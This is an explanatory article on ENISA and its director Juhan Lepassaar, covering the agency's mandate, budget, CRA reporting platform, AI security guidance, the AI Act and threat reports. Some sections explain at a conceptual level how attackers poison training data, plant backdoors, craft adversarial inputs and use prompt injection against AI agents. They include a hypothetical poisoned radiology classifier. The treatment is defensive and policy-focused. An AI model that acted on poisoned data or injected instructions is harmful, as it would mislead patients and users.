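# Juhan Lepassaar and ENISA on AI and cybersecurity

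## Juhan Lepassaar, the EU's cybersecurity agency and the case for enlarging it

Juhan Lepassaar is an Estonian official who has headed ENISA, the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, since October 2019. ENISA advises EU institutions and governments on protecting computer systems, helps national cybersecurity teams work together when an attack crosses borders, and runs a few EU-wide services. Its work on artificial intelligence grew out of these duties. AI systems are software, so attackers can break into them or trick them. Attackers also use AI themselves, for instance to write convincing scam messages, and the strongest models of 2026 find software flaws fast enough to strain the people who have to repair them. ENISA has few powers of its own to deal with these threats, and Lepassaar considers its staff far too small.

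Lepassaar's background is in EU administration. He started in the Estonian Government Office, where for five years he led the national system for coordinating EU affairs and advised the prime minister, according to his biography on ENISA's *The Executive Director* page. He then spent six years at the European Commission, including as head of cabinet (chief of staff) to Andrus Ansip, the vice-president responsible for the Digital Single Market. In that post he led the preparation and negotiation of the Cybersecurity Act, the 2019 regulation that set up EU cybersecurity certification and gave a permanent mandate to ENISA, which he went on to run.

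ENISA's Management Board selected Lepassaar on 16 July 2019, according to Estonian World's *Estonian Juhan Lepassaar to become the EU’s new cybersecurity boss*. At his hearing before the European Parliament's industry committee that September, Mikuláš Peksa, a Czech member of the Greens/EFA group, questioned his skills because his CV listed training as an interior designer and a political scientist. Petitjean's *Candidate for position of Executive Director of ENISA, Juhan Lepassaar* reports that he answered by pointing to his work for Ansip and the Estonian government. He gave the committee priorities that included carrying out existing law, bringing experts together and learning from incidents, but Petitjean's list of them does not mention AI. He took office on 16 October 2019, and ENISA announced that the board voted in 2024 to extend his term by five years, to October 2029.

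### What ENISA may and may not do

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. An exploit is a working method or program that uses it, and a patch is the maker's correction. Once somebody finds a flaw, attackers and defenders are in a race, and much of cybersecurity policy concerns who hears about the flaw and how soon. Computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs), usually national ones, handle such cases day to day.

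Three EU laws recur in ENISA's work on AI. The NIS2 directive sets security and incident-reporting duties for essential and important organisations. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including software. The AI Act regulates AI, with duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

ENISA enforces none of them, and it cannot inspect or fine companies. Christina Rupp's *ENISA* (2025), a study for the Berlin think tank Interface, describes the agency's position and assesses whether it is fit for purpose. The EU set up ENISA in Greece in 2004, and its headquarters are in Athens. Its legal basis is the EU's power to harmonise rules for the internal market, and Lepassaar called it an "internal market agency" in 2020. Member states remain responsible for national security. Within those limits, ENISA advises on law and policy, drafts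 certification schemes, organises exercises, analyses threats and provides the secretariat for the network in which national CSIRTs cooperate. It can also help a government handle a large incident if the government asks.

Other bodies hold those powers. National authorities supervise companies under NIS2, and national CSIRTs respond to incidents. CERT-EU, a separate service, protects the EU's own institutions and agencies. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. So if a new model turns out to be dangerously good at breaking into computers, ENISA can warn and advise, while the AI Office deals with the developer.

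The Management Board sets ENISA's strategy and adopts its work programme and budget. Each member state has one vote on the board, and the Commission also has votes. The Commission's two representatives on the June 2026 board list are directors from its digital-policy and IT departments (ENISA, 2026). The Commission also proposes candidates for executive director, assesses the director's performance and reviews the whole agency every five years. The executive director manages the staff and the money, but Parliament and the Council of national governments set the size of the budget each year, working from the Commission's draft. Lepassaar therefore has to get the larger budget he wants partly from the Commission and national governments, which are also represented on his board.

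### The Single Reporting Platform

ENISA's most concrete new job comes from the CRA. Since 11 September 2026, anyone who puts a product with digital elements on the EU market has had to report two kinds of event. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning a flaw for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in somebody's system without permission. The other is a severe incident affecting the product's security. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for manufacturers, sets out the timetable:

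1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event, the manufacturer sends an early warning.
2. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends a fuller notification with an initial assessment.
3. A final report follows. For an exploited vulnerability it is due no later than 14 days after a patch or other remedy becomes available, and for a severe incident within a month of the 72-hour notification.

The manufacturer files all of this once, through an online system called the Single Reporting Platform, and picks one national CSIRT as coordinator, normally the one in the country where the company makes most decisions about its products' security. That CSIRT and ENISA receive the report at the same time. The CSIRT then forwards it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available and shares some of it with market surveillance authorities, which enforce the law.

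When sharing a report could itself do harm, the manufacturer can mark it as particularly exceptional, and the CSIRT may then hold it back from the other countries. ENISA sees only part of such a report until the CSIRT releases the rest. The national teams therefore keep control of the sensitive decisions, while ENISA builds, secures and runs the system, staffs a helpdesk, writes trend reports and, with the manufacturer's agreement, adds publicly known flaws to a European vulnerability database.

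According to *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the duty covers products already on the market, including those the manufacturer no longer supports. It does not cover flaws that a researcher or an AI model has found but nobody has yet exploited. The platform is due to accept voluntary reports of such flaws in a later phase.

*ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) reported that ENISA opened the platform on the day the reporting duty began. Lepassaar said that streamlined reporting would help to build "a more resilient Digital Single Market". According to the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu, ENISA published the list of coordinating CSIRTs a week before the launch and the platform's web address only the day before, so no company could rehearse in the live system.

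The first version also has no programming interface through which a company's own software could file reports, so a person has to type each one into a web form. It works only in English. By mid-October ENISA still listed both gaps, along with a fault in the countdown that reminds manufacturers of the 72-hour deadline. The countdown runs for 48 hours after they file the early warning, so a company that files after two hours sees a deadline at hour 50, and the system may mark its report as overdue almost a day too soon. ENISA says it will correct this in a future release.

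ENISA complains of thin staffing, so it deserves some credit for meeting the legal date. It is harder to tell whether the platform helps defenders, because ENISA's October guide gives no count of notifications and the agency has until September 2028 to deliver the first trend report.

### "Losing massively"

Lepassaar made his bluntest case for a bigger agency in a January 2026 interview with Politico. "We're losing this game, and we're losing massively," he said, in a passage that the Internet Security Alliance, an industry lobby, repeated in *The European Epiphany on Cybersecurity “We Are Losing –Massively*. Florentine's *EU must totally rethink cyber defense, chief says* summarised the rest of his argument from another outlet's account. Lepassaar cited attacks on Poland's power grid and more than 5,000 attacks a minute on Germany's central bank, and argued that raising conventional defence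 budgets while neglecting cyber defence leaves a "loophole". He also said the Commission's plan to give ENISA more staff did not go far enough. "We just don't need an upgrade. We need a rethink," he said, by which he meant new cyber defence infrastructure at EU level.

Lepassaar's evidence is uneven. Figures such as 5,000 attacks a minute usually count automated attempts, nearly all of which fail, so they are a poor guide to damage. His claim that the time attackers need to exploit a software flaw has fallen from two months to a single day is more important. Florentine's summary does not connect this with AI, but if the claim is even roughly right, it changes what a body like ENISA is for. Yearly reports and guidance documents are suitable when defenders have weeks to respond, but when they have one day, someone has to be on duty to receive a warning and pass it on.

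It also shows the limits of the CRA deadlines. A manufacturer has 24 hours to send its early warning, starting only when it learns that attackers are already at work. The platform can shorten the time during which other countries remain unaware, but it doesn't help the first victims.

Lepassaar has an interest in the matter because he heads the agency that would receive the money, but the staffing record mostly supports him. A 2007 evaluation concluded that ENISA, which then had 56 staff, needed at least 100. It had 84 by the next big evaluation, in 2017, passed 100 only in 2021, and employed 113 in 2023, according to figures that Rupp collected for Interface.

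ENISA's budget has grown much faster than its staff. In 2023 the budget was 44 million euros, of which 15 million paid for the Cybersecurity Support Action, a temporary programme of emergency help for member states. Between 2005 and 2023 the budget rose by 598 per cent, or 360 per cent without that programme, while the staff grew by 126 per cent. These percentages imply that the agency began with about 50 people and a little over 6 million euros. ENISA has therefore not been starved of funds since its foundation, but there is a better case that its workforce has fallen behind its work, because most of the new laws arrived late in that period. NIS2 added a vulnerability database and a report every two years on the state of EU cybersecurity, and the CRA added the reporting platform, with 12 million euros of separate funding.

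For 2024, ENISA asked for 8 million euros more and the equivalent of 17.5 extra full-time staff, and got neither. For 2025, it asked for six more staff and about 3 million euros. The Commission granted two posts, which it had already promised in the CRA's financial plan, but did not increase the budget. By then, ENISA's board had written to the responsible commissioner, Thierry Breton, to ask for adequate resources. The agency's report for 2023 recorded staff satisfaction below target, mainly because of time pressure and stress.

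The European Commission responded on 20 January 2026 with its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which would replace the Cybersecurity Act with new rules for ENISA, certification and the security of technology supply chains. Table.Media's *Leak of Cybersecurity Act* (2026) described a draft, leaked the day before, that would give the agency more money and staff. According to Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger in *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, the main change for ENISA is a stronger operational mandate, with active participation in the CSIRT network and in EU-CyCLONe, the network through which national officials manage cyber crises.

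Parliament's research service found that the Commission had made a strong case for reform but had left several gaps in its analysis, according to Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps*. The proposal went to Parliament's industry committee, and none of it takes effect until Parliament and the Council agree on a text. ENISA has kept pressing its case in the meantime. Florian Pennings, one of its senior officers, told Tar in April that the overhaul would specifically need more senior technical experts (*Cybersecurity rules revision needs senior expertise, EU agency ENISA says*, 2026). In July, the agency added in a paper on frontier AI models that its capacity may need strengthening.

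### What money would not fix

Rupp's study for Interface is a useful check on Lepassaar's argument because it appeared ten months before the interview. Of the six challenges she identifies, only one, a workforce too small for its tasks, is directly about resources, and on that point she agrees with him.

Expectations of ENISA keep rising because each new law brings in more companies and authorities that want its help. In the Commission's consultation on the agency, Microsoft and an industry association, the Information Technology Industry Council, asked ENISA to pay more attention to AI and quantum computing. The City of Stockholm wanted training material in more languages. ENISA's international work has also grown, through cooperation agreements with Ukraine and the United States in 2023. More money for staff could help ENISA meet some of these requests, but the extra staff would also attract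 new ones. Rupp advises ENISA to choose whom to serve first and to tell the others about that choice.

The remaining three are of a different kind. The EU has repeatedly set up new bodies whose tasks overlap with ENISA's. It put a cybersecurity competence centre in Bucharest to deal with research and skills, which were already in ENISA's mandate. The Commission then built its own centre for analysing the cyber situation. Responsibilities are just as untidy at national level. Under the first NIS directive, 14 countries named a single authority to supervise the organisations it covered, while Croatia, Denmark, Finland and Poland each named seven. A bigger ENISA could send more people to coordination meetings with all these bodies, but somebody else would still have to decide who does what.

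Politics is another obstacle. Lepassaar has described ENISA as a technical agency that does not apply political standards, though he has also conceded that the cybersecurity debate is no longer purely technical. Governments disagreed about the agency's planned certification scheme for cloud services on grounds of foreign and security policy, and the process gave ENISA no means of settling such a dispute. Danish authorities suggested moving these political disputes to a working party of the Council. Lepassaar's own conduct has also shifted. Two months after the Politico interview, he discussed Europe's readiness with two members of the Eastern Frontline Group, an alliance of MEPs concerned with the states that border Russia, on the podcast behind The Parliament Magazine's *Europe Under Cyber Attack* (2026). This is a sensible way to seek votes, but it is slightly at odds with the idea of a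 purely technical agency.

The hardest of the six is how operational ENISA should become, and on this question Lepassaar's rethink meets resistance from member states. They do not oppose the agency itself. In December 2024 the Council called for "adequate resources" for ENISA and invited the Commission to strengthen its support for operational cooperation, while respecting national competences. Six months earlier it had told the agency to set clear priorities and to support member states "through existing structures". In early 2025 the Commission proposed that ENISA host a support centre for hospitals, which raised the prospect of the agency dealing directly with organisations inside a country. Some member states strongly oppose such a role, according to Interface, though Rupp does not name them.

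New EU-level infrastructure like that Lepassaar wants would probably meet the same objection, however well the EU funded it. In Rupp's account, policymakers can make the agency fit for purpose by either funding its current mandate fully or narrowing the mandate to fit its budget. Lepassaar is asking for more than full funding of the current mandate, while governments that guard their control over national security have reason to prefer something closer to a narrower one.

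## ENISA's guidance on securing AI systems and its place in EU law

ENISA's work on AI began with giving advice, which governments accept as well within its mandate. Between December 2020 and June 2023, the agency published four main papers on protecting AI systems from attack. The papers are not binding. The EU was negotiating the AI Act, which is binding, in the same years, so part of the papers' value lies in how well they prepared developers and national authorities for it.

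### From a list of threats to a list of controls

The first paper, ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), catalogues threats to AI systems. ENISA wrote it with a working group of 15 outside experts from organisations such as Airbus, Mastercard and Germany's federal cybersecurity office. The paper divides the life of an AI system into 12 stages, beginning with setting a business goal and including collecting data, training the model and maintaining it in use. It sorts what needs protection into six categories, including the data, the model and the people who handle them. It lists 74 threats, which include natural disasters and lawsuits as well as attacks.

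The catalogue is useful for checking that nothing is missing, but it gives little help with what to do next. The last of the five steps in ENISA's method was to find out whether a particular system is vulnerable, and ENISA left most of that step to later work. In ENISA's announcement of the paper, Lepassaar said that a common understanding of the threats would be key to Europe's "widespread deployment and acceptance" of AI.

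A year later the agency turned to defences. ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) deals with machine learning, in which a system learns a task from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. After reviewing more than 200 documents, ENISA linked six main threats to the weaknesses behind them, and those weaknesses to 37 security controls. Three kinds of attack matter most for the law that followed:

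- **Data poisoning.** The attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns the wrong behaviour. This can make the model worse in general, or plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that produces the answer the attacker wants.
- **Evasion.** The attacker leaves the model alone and makes a small change to an input, such as an image, that causes a large change in the output. ENISA compares it to an optical illusion. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.
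- **Model or data disclosure.** The model's internal values or its data leak out. An attacker can sometimes get at them without breaking in, by sending the model many chosen inputs and studying the answers.

Only 16 of the 37 controls are specific to machine learning. The other 21 are ordinary security measures, such as restricting access, keeping an inventory, checking software from outside suppliers, and including the AI system in plans for handling incidents. Including these measures is sensible because an attacker can get into a training database by guessing its password, without knowing anything about machine learning.

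ENISA acknowledged that the specialised controls have drawbacks. Differential privacy, a mathematical method of limiting what a model can reveal about any one person, can greatly reduce performance. A model whose decisions are easy to explain may also be easier to fool. Hiding the model's confidence scores makes attacks harder, but ENISA noted that attackers often need very little information. It also conceded that nobody had validated these controls in depth, so an organisation that adopted all of them could not know how much safer it had become.

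### A poisoned X-ray classifier

ENISA later applied the method to an invented but realistic case in *Cybersecurity and Privacy in AI* (2023). A radiology practice wants to diagnose osteoporosis faster. It trains a model on former patients' X-rays, which its radiologists have labelled as diseased or healthy. For each new patient, a computer sends the model the scan and the patient's age, sex and body mass index. The model returns a probability of disease, and the radiologist makes the diagnosis.

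During training, software compares the model's answer for each image with the label and adjusts the model to shrink the difference. The label is the only standard of truth, so if one radiologist deliberately labels diseased bones as healthy, each false label makes the model slightly more likely to miss the disease. ENISA suggests several motives, including prejudice against a group of patients, fear that AI will replace radiologists, and money from a rival practice.

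Patients could suffer permanent injury as a result. ENISA considers the danger smaller because the model only assists a trained doctor, but warns in the same paper that radiologists may trust the tool too much and spend too little time on the image. The doctor's review is therefore weakest as a safeguard in busy practices, which are the most likely to buy the tool.

ENISA lists 29 controls for the practice, covering privacy as well as security. The simplest ones look strongest against this attack. Other practitioners can verify the labels, the practice can limit and log who changes them, and someone can monitor the model's performance in use. The technical defences are more limited. Enlarging the training set dilutes poisoned data meant to lower accuracy, but it works less well against a backdoor. STRIP, another technique in the 2021 paper, alters the inputs and measures how much the predictions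 vary, which can expose a hidden trigger. It would not detect a radiologist mislabelling women's scans, because that attack uses no trigger.

### Which standards were good enough

Technical standards normally set out how a developer can prove that a system is secure enough, which a list of controls does not do. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a March 2023 paper for ENISA (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), examined which existing standards would serve this purpose.

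In its 2023 report *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, ENISA distinguished two meanings of AI security. The narrow sense is protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system and its data. The broad sense adds qualities that make AI trustworthy, such as accuracy, human oversight, transparency and good data. ENISA mainly used the narrow sense but argued that the two overlap, because a person who supervises a system to catch its mistakes may also be the first to notice an attack.

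For cybersecurity in the narrow sense, ENISA concluded that general standards cover much of what is needed, mainly ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 on information security and ISO 9001 on quality management. It reasoned that AI is essentially software, so rules for software can apply to it if somebody explains how. For example, a quality standard may already require protection against "data manipulation" without mentioning that data poisoning is a form of it.

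Bezombes and colleagues set out the limits of this argument. An organisation complies with ISO/IEC 27001 as a whole, but an attack hits one system, so the radiology practice could hold a valid certificate and still run the poisoned classifier. Existing standards also gave too little guidance on tracing the origins of data and components, and on metrics and tests for models that can never be fully accurate. Systems that keep learning from live data were even harder to cover, because the quality of that data is hard to check in real time. No standard adequately described the skills needed to audit and certify AI systems. Research on poisoning and adversarial examples was too immature to support complete standards.

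In ENISA's *Mind the Gap in Standardisation of Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2023, Lepassaar discussed chatbots and said that the questions AI raised came down to "our capacity to assess its impact, to monitor and control it". He added that adequate standards would help to protect AI systems and the data they process. The gaps that Bezombes and colleagues had found were largely in the capacity to assess AI, so his confidence in standards went somewhat beyond the evidence.

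### Three layers, and authorities that were not ready

The fourth paper, *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023), arose from a Commission request for good practices covering the whole life of an AI system and an account of what national authorities were doing. It arranges the practices in three layers. The first secures the computers and networks the AI runs on, the second deals with threats specific to AI, and the third adds what is needed in a particular sector, such as energy or health. For the radiology practice, that means securing the cloud server, then checking the training labels, then following the rules for medical data.

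Polemi and Praça also surveyed the national authorities responsible for AI or cybersecurity and concluded that their readiness was low. This was probably the most consequential finding in the four papers, because such authorities are responsible for much of the AI Act's enforcement. Polemi and Praça also expected that the technical standards would most likely not be ready when the Act entered into force, and the standards were still not ready when it did in August 2024.

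ENISA released the framework at a conference on AI cybersecurity in June 2023. According to ENISA's *Is Secure and Trusted AI Possible?*, Lepassaar told the conference that securing AI and protecting privacy required people to "scrutinise how these systems work", and that security had to be balanced against performance. He said the agency was "ready to get up to speed" to support policymakers as generative AI developed rapidly.

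That last remark is nearly an admission of the main complaint about the guidance today, that it is voluntary and predates current models. The 2021 paper sorts 40 algorithms by tasks such as recognising images and predicting prices. The six threats it lists do not include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI model later reads and follows. Prompt injection matters much more when a model works as an agent with access to files and accounts, because an attacker can then steal documents as well as cause wrong answers.

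Much of the older advice still applies. An agent with few permissions can do less damage if it is tricked, and training data from the open internet is easier to poison than a hospital's archive. In July 2024 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) issued *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report*, which separates defences against attacks on training from defences against attacks on a finished model. In January 2026 ETSI announced EN 304 223, a European standard with baseline security requirements that extend to generative AI. ENISA (2026) published initial recommendations for the "frontier AI era" that July, though these are mainly about helping defenders face attacks at machine speed. The older papers are still a reasonable foundation for securing an AI system, but a company that deploys agents needs more than they offer.

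### What Article 15 requires

ENISA's guidance is voluntary, but this matters less where the AI Act applies, because Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Accuracy concerns how often the system is right, robustness how well it copes with errors and unexpected situations, and cybersecurity how well it resists people who try to alter its use, outputs or performance.

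The draft article that Bezombes and colleagues examined named data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws, and required measures to prevent and control such attacks. The final text adds the poisoning of ready-made components and attacks on confidentiality, and also requires measures to detect, respond to and resolve attacks. The law therefore now includes all three kinds of attack described above. ENISA deserves little credit for these terms, since researchers already used them and the Commission's draft came out eight months before the 2021 paper.

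These measures are required only "where appropriate", and only for high-risk systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and AI for listed uses such as border control and critical infrastructure. Under the AI Act, a system's intended use first determines whether Article 15 applies. As Bezombes and colleagues pointed out, this differs from the usual approach in cybersecurity, which considers both the likelihood of an attack and the damage it would do. A popular system can be an attractive target but fall outside the high-risk category, although the makers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

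The osteoporosis tool would normally count as high-risk. Software that helps to diagnose disease is usually a medical device, and the AI Act as adopted in 2024 treats it as high-risk if the device rules require an outside body to assess it. Its provider would have to show suitable measures against poisoning, and the label checks and access logs from ENISA's list would help as evidence. The malicious radiologist may not fit the part of the article that refers to "unauthorised third parties", because the radiologist is an insider with permission to label images. However, the passage on manipulated training data has no such restriction, and the Act's separate rules on data quality also apply.

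Most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were originally to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and lawmakers took it up in 2026. It moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their makers change the design significantly.

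Late standards were a main reason for the delay. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to deliver standards for the Act by April 2025, and they missed the date. Their joint committee on AI took on a cybersecurity standard, known in draft as prEN 18282. A system that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet Article 15, but only after the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. ETSI wrote EN 304 223 as a general baseline, so it can't take the place of such a standard.

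### The route through the Cyber Resilience Act

Many AI systems also fall under the CRA. Besides reporting incidents, manufacturers must design products securely, release them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and handle flaws and updates properly afterwards. Article 12 of the CRA saves them from proving the same thing twice. A high-risk AI system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirement of Article 15 on three conditions:

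1. The product meets the CRA's essential security requirements.
2. The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet the CRA's requirements too.
3. The manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 demands.

Under the third condition, a manufacturer cannot claim compliance with the AI Act by securing the software around the model while ignoring poisoned training data. Article 12 also leaves the duties on accuracy and robustness unchanged. The assessment normally follows the AI Act's procedure. There are exceptions for some products that the CRA treats as important or critical, so that a lighter check under the AI Act does not replace a stricter one under the CRA.

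The osteoporosis tool can't use this route because the CRA excludes products covered by the EU's medical device rules, so its provider must show compliance with Article 15 directly. The timing for other products is tight but workable, because the CRA's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the postponed date for the AI Act's listed uses.

### Certification without an AI scheme

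A cybersecurity certificate could provide similar evidence. Under the Cybersecurity Act, the Commission asks ENISA to prepare a candidate certification scheme. ENISA drafts it with experts, national authorities give an opinion, and the Commission adopts the result as law. A scheme can offer basic, substantial and high levels of assurance, with more demanding tests at each level. At the basic level, a scheme may let manufacturers assess their own products. Certification is voluntary unless another law requires it.

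Progress has been slow. According to ENISA's *Exploring the Feasibility of EU Cybersecurity Certification in support of New Technologies* (2023), expert groups were working on three schemes in May 2023. Only the one based on the Common Criteria, an international method for testing product security, has since come into use. ENISA's *2025 Consolidated Annual Activity Report* (2026) covers the later steps for 5G, digital wallets and managed security services.

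| Scheme | Position |
|---|---|
| Common Criteria products | Adopted in January 2024, in use since February 2025 |
| Cloud services | Stalled over whether to demand protection from non-EU law |
| 5G network equipment | ENISA submitted a candidate to the Commission in 2025 |
| EU Digital Identity Wallet | In drafting in 2025 |
| Managed security services | ENISA began drafting in 2025 |
| AI | ENISA studied feasibility in 2023; no scheme followed |

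In spring 2023 ENISA was examining whether a certification scheme for AI was needed and feasible, and it presented preliminary observations at its certification conference that May. ENISA's February 2024 talk to an ETSI conference, *European Approach to AI Cybersecurity*, still described certification as a possible way to show compliance with the AI Act. The Management Board's review of certification work in 2025 does not mention an AI scheme.

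Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a high-risk system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but only as far as the certificate covers them. A Common Criteria certificate might show that the radiology software controls access properly, but it would not show whether the training data contained false labels unless the evaluation also examined that data.

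The Commission's January 2026 proposal to replace the Cybersecurity Act would speed up the development of certification schemes by setting a default of 12 months. It would also let organisations certify their overall security, and would deal with risky suppliers in a separate part of the law. This might free the cloud scheme from the political dispute that has delayed it. A faster procedure would help less with AI, because the obstacle in 2023 was the lack of a reliable way to test for poisoning and evasion.

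Lepassaar was listed as a keynote speaker at the 2026 certification conference in Ayia Napa. The agenda described in Digital Watch's *ENISA conference in Cyprus to focus on EU cybersecurity certification* (2026) had sessions on the proposed new Cybersecurity Act, digital wallets, managed security services and certification bottlenecks, but none on a scheme for AI.

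## AI in ENISA's threat reports and the warning before the 2024 European elections

ENISA's guidance papers dealt with attacks on AI systems. Its annual Threat Landscape covers all kinds of cyberattacks on the EU, including those in which attackers use AI. ENISA gathers the report's percentages differently from crime statistics, and very few of them concern AI.

### How ENISA counts attacks

*ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the report. Analysts collect incidents mainly from public sources, such as security companies' research and attackers' own announcements. They add anonymised information from member states and from members of ENISA's Cyber Partnership Programme, through which companies share what they see. They then sort each incident by type, motive and the victim's sector. ENISA relies on national authorities and private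 security firms to say who was behind an attack. It revised the method in 2025 to cover the whole process, from deciding what to look for to collecting readers' feedback, according to *ENISA Cybersecurity Threat Landscape Methodology* (Bortolaso, 2025).

ENISA defines a cyber incident as an event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of systems, networks or data. Incidents include distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many computers flood a website with traffic until nobody can reach it, and ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal an organisation's data and demand money. They vary greatly in severity, from an hour's outage of a town website to a ransomware attack that stops a hospital working.

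A deepfake, a realistic fake video or audio clip made with AI, is not an incident in this sense because it does not involve breaking into a system. ENISA therefore takes its cases of information manipulation from the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service. All the cases in the 2025 edition were suspected Russian activity, and ENISA warned against inferring general trends from them.

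The method also overrepresents attackers who publicise their attacks. Groups that run DDoS or ransomware attacks often announce them at once, while spying campaigns typically become known between six months and more than four years later.

Comparing one year with the next is even harder. ENISA's *Cyber Threats* page explains that earlier editions covered July to June. The 2026 edition switched to the calendar year, so the two latest editions both cover the first half of 2025. *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the 2026 edition's total as 8,257 incidents.

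| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2024 to June 2025 | January to December 2025 |
| Incidents | 4,875 | 8,257 |
| DDoS attacks | 76.7% | 51.3% |
| Break-ins | 17.8% ("intrusions") | 39.5% ("unauthorised access") |
| Public administration as victim | 38.2% | 31.8% |

The percentages imply that the number of DDoS attacks rose from about 3,700 to 4,200, even though their share of incidents fell. All other incidents rose from about 1,100 to 4,000. Attackers are unlikely to have become three and a half times as active between two periods that overlap by half, so much of the increase probably comes from what ENISA collected and how it labelled it. ENISA (2026) disclosed that it had used AI to help collect and process data for the new edition. CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, similarly attributed growth in recorded cybercrime in its *Threat Landscape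 Report 2025* partly to a real trend and partly to its own expanded monitoring, which used automation and AI.

### The 2024 election warning

ENISA presented the October 2023 edition of its threat report as a warning about the European Parliament elections of June 2024. It pointed to AI chatbots, which can produce false stories and scam messages cheaply, as well as deepfakes and other manipulation of information. Lepassaar said that trust in the electoral process depended both on secure infrastructure and on the integrity and availability of information.

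The preparations that followed dealt mainly with cyber incidents. On 21 November 2023, Parliament, the Commission and ENISA held an exercise in Brussels with national election and cybersecurity authorities to test their plans for responding to such an incident during the vote.

Lepassaar returned to both dangers in an Associated Press interview on 28 May 2024, nine days before voting began (Gatopoulos, 2024, *Hacktivist attacks on Europe have doubled since 2023*). He said that hacktivist attacks, which are politically motivated and usually meant to cause disruption, had doubled against European infrastructure between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024. Gatopoulos reported that many of the attacks had been traced to Russia-backed groups and that some targeted election-related services. Lepassaar called the attacks "part of the Russian war of aggression" and said that attackers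 often tested their methods in Ukraine first, mostly without success.

He was less specific about AI. He said that national cybersecurity agencies, among others, had emphasised that AI-enabled disinformation "is a big threat", but he gave no figure for it.

The warning about hacktivists came true in a mild form. On 6 June, when the Netherlands became the first country to vote, a pro-Russian group claimed responsibility for DDoS attacks on the websites of Dutch political parties. The attacks made some sites hard to reach but did not stop anyone from voting. In a more serious attack a few days earlier, hackers had broken into the network of Germany's Christian Democrats.

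The warning about AI did not come true that June. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found 11 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation across the European elections and the French parliamentary election that followed, and no clear evidence that they had affected the results. Such a count misses material shared in private groups, and a slow loss of trust is difficult to measure, but enough deepfakes to swing a European election would have been hard to overlook.

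A more serious case came half a year later in Romania. The Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024, after intelligence agencies presented findings about Russian-linked operations in favour of the far-right candidate. Boutemeur and colleagues list coordinated social media campaigns "with AI-driven misinformation" and alleged cyberattacks among those operations. They do not separate the effect of AI from that of the coordinated accounts, so the case supports concern about manipulation more clearly than concern about AI.

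Preparation may be one reason the June election went well. It plausibly helped with the cyberattacks, since officials who have rehearsed an outage can restore a service faster. It is a less convincing explanation for the scarcity of deepfakes, because ENISA's exercise could not have stopped anyone from making one. The Commission's separate test with large online platforms in April 2024 was closer to that problem. Lepassaar was right about the cyberattacks, which he could count. The concern he repeated about AI was reasonable at the time but turned out to be premature for this election.

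### Where the 80 per cent figure came from

AI is much more prominent in the 2025 edition. The summary calls it "a defining element of the threat landscape" and states that by early 2025 AI-supported phishing campaigns reportedly made up "more than 80 percent of observed social engineering activity worldwide". Phishing uses false messages to trick people, typically into giving up a password or running a harmful program. Social engineering is the wider term for attacks that rely on deceiving people.

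The figure came from KnowBe4, a company that sells security training and email protection, and not from ENISA's 4,875 incidents. In the chapter on AI, Boutemeur and colleagues state it more narrowly, writing that over 80 per cent of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 used AI to some extent, and they cite a KnowBe4 report in a footnote. That report was based on data from the company's own product, KnowBe4 Defend. It found that 82.6 per cent of the phishing emails analysed "exhibited some use of AI", according to the company's announcement, which IT Security Guru (2025) reproduced.

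KnowBe4's figure covered only emails that one company's product had examined. ENISA's chapter applied it to all phishing emails identified in the period, and its summary applied it to social engineering worldwide, which also includes phone calls, text messages and fake web pages. "Some use of AI" is also a weak condition, since it could cover a criminal who had a chatbot correct the grammar of a message that would have worked anyway. The figure therefore suggests that AI has become a common writing tool for scammers, which is believable, but it does not measure how many more people they deceive by using it.

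KnowBe4 then repeated the larger claim in *Phishing Remains the Top Initial Access Vector in Cyberattacks Across Europe*, which quotes ENISA's sentence about social engineering worldwide as a finding of ENISA's researchers. A reader could easily mistake KnowBe4 and ENISA for independent sources. KnowBe4 later gave an even higher share, according to IT Security Guru's *86% of Phishing Attacks are AI Driven, KnowBe4 Research Finds* (2026).

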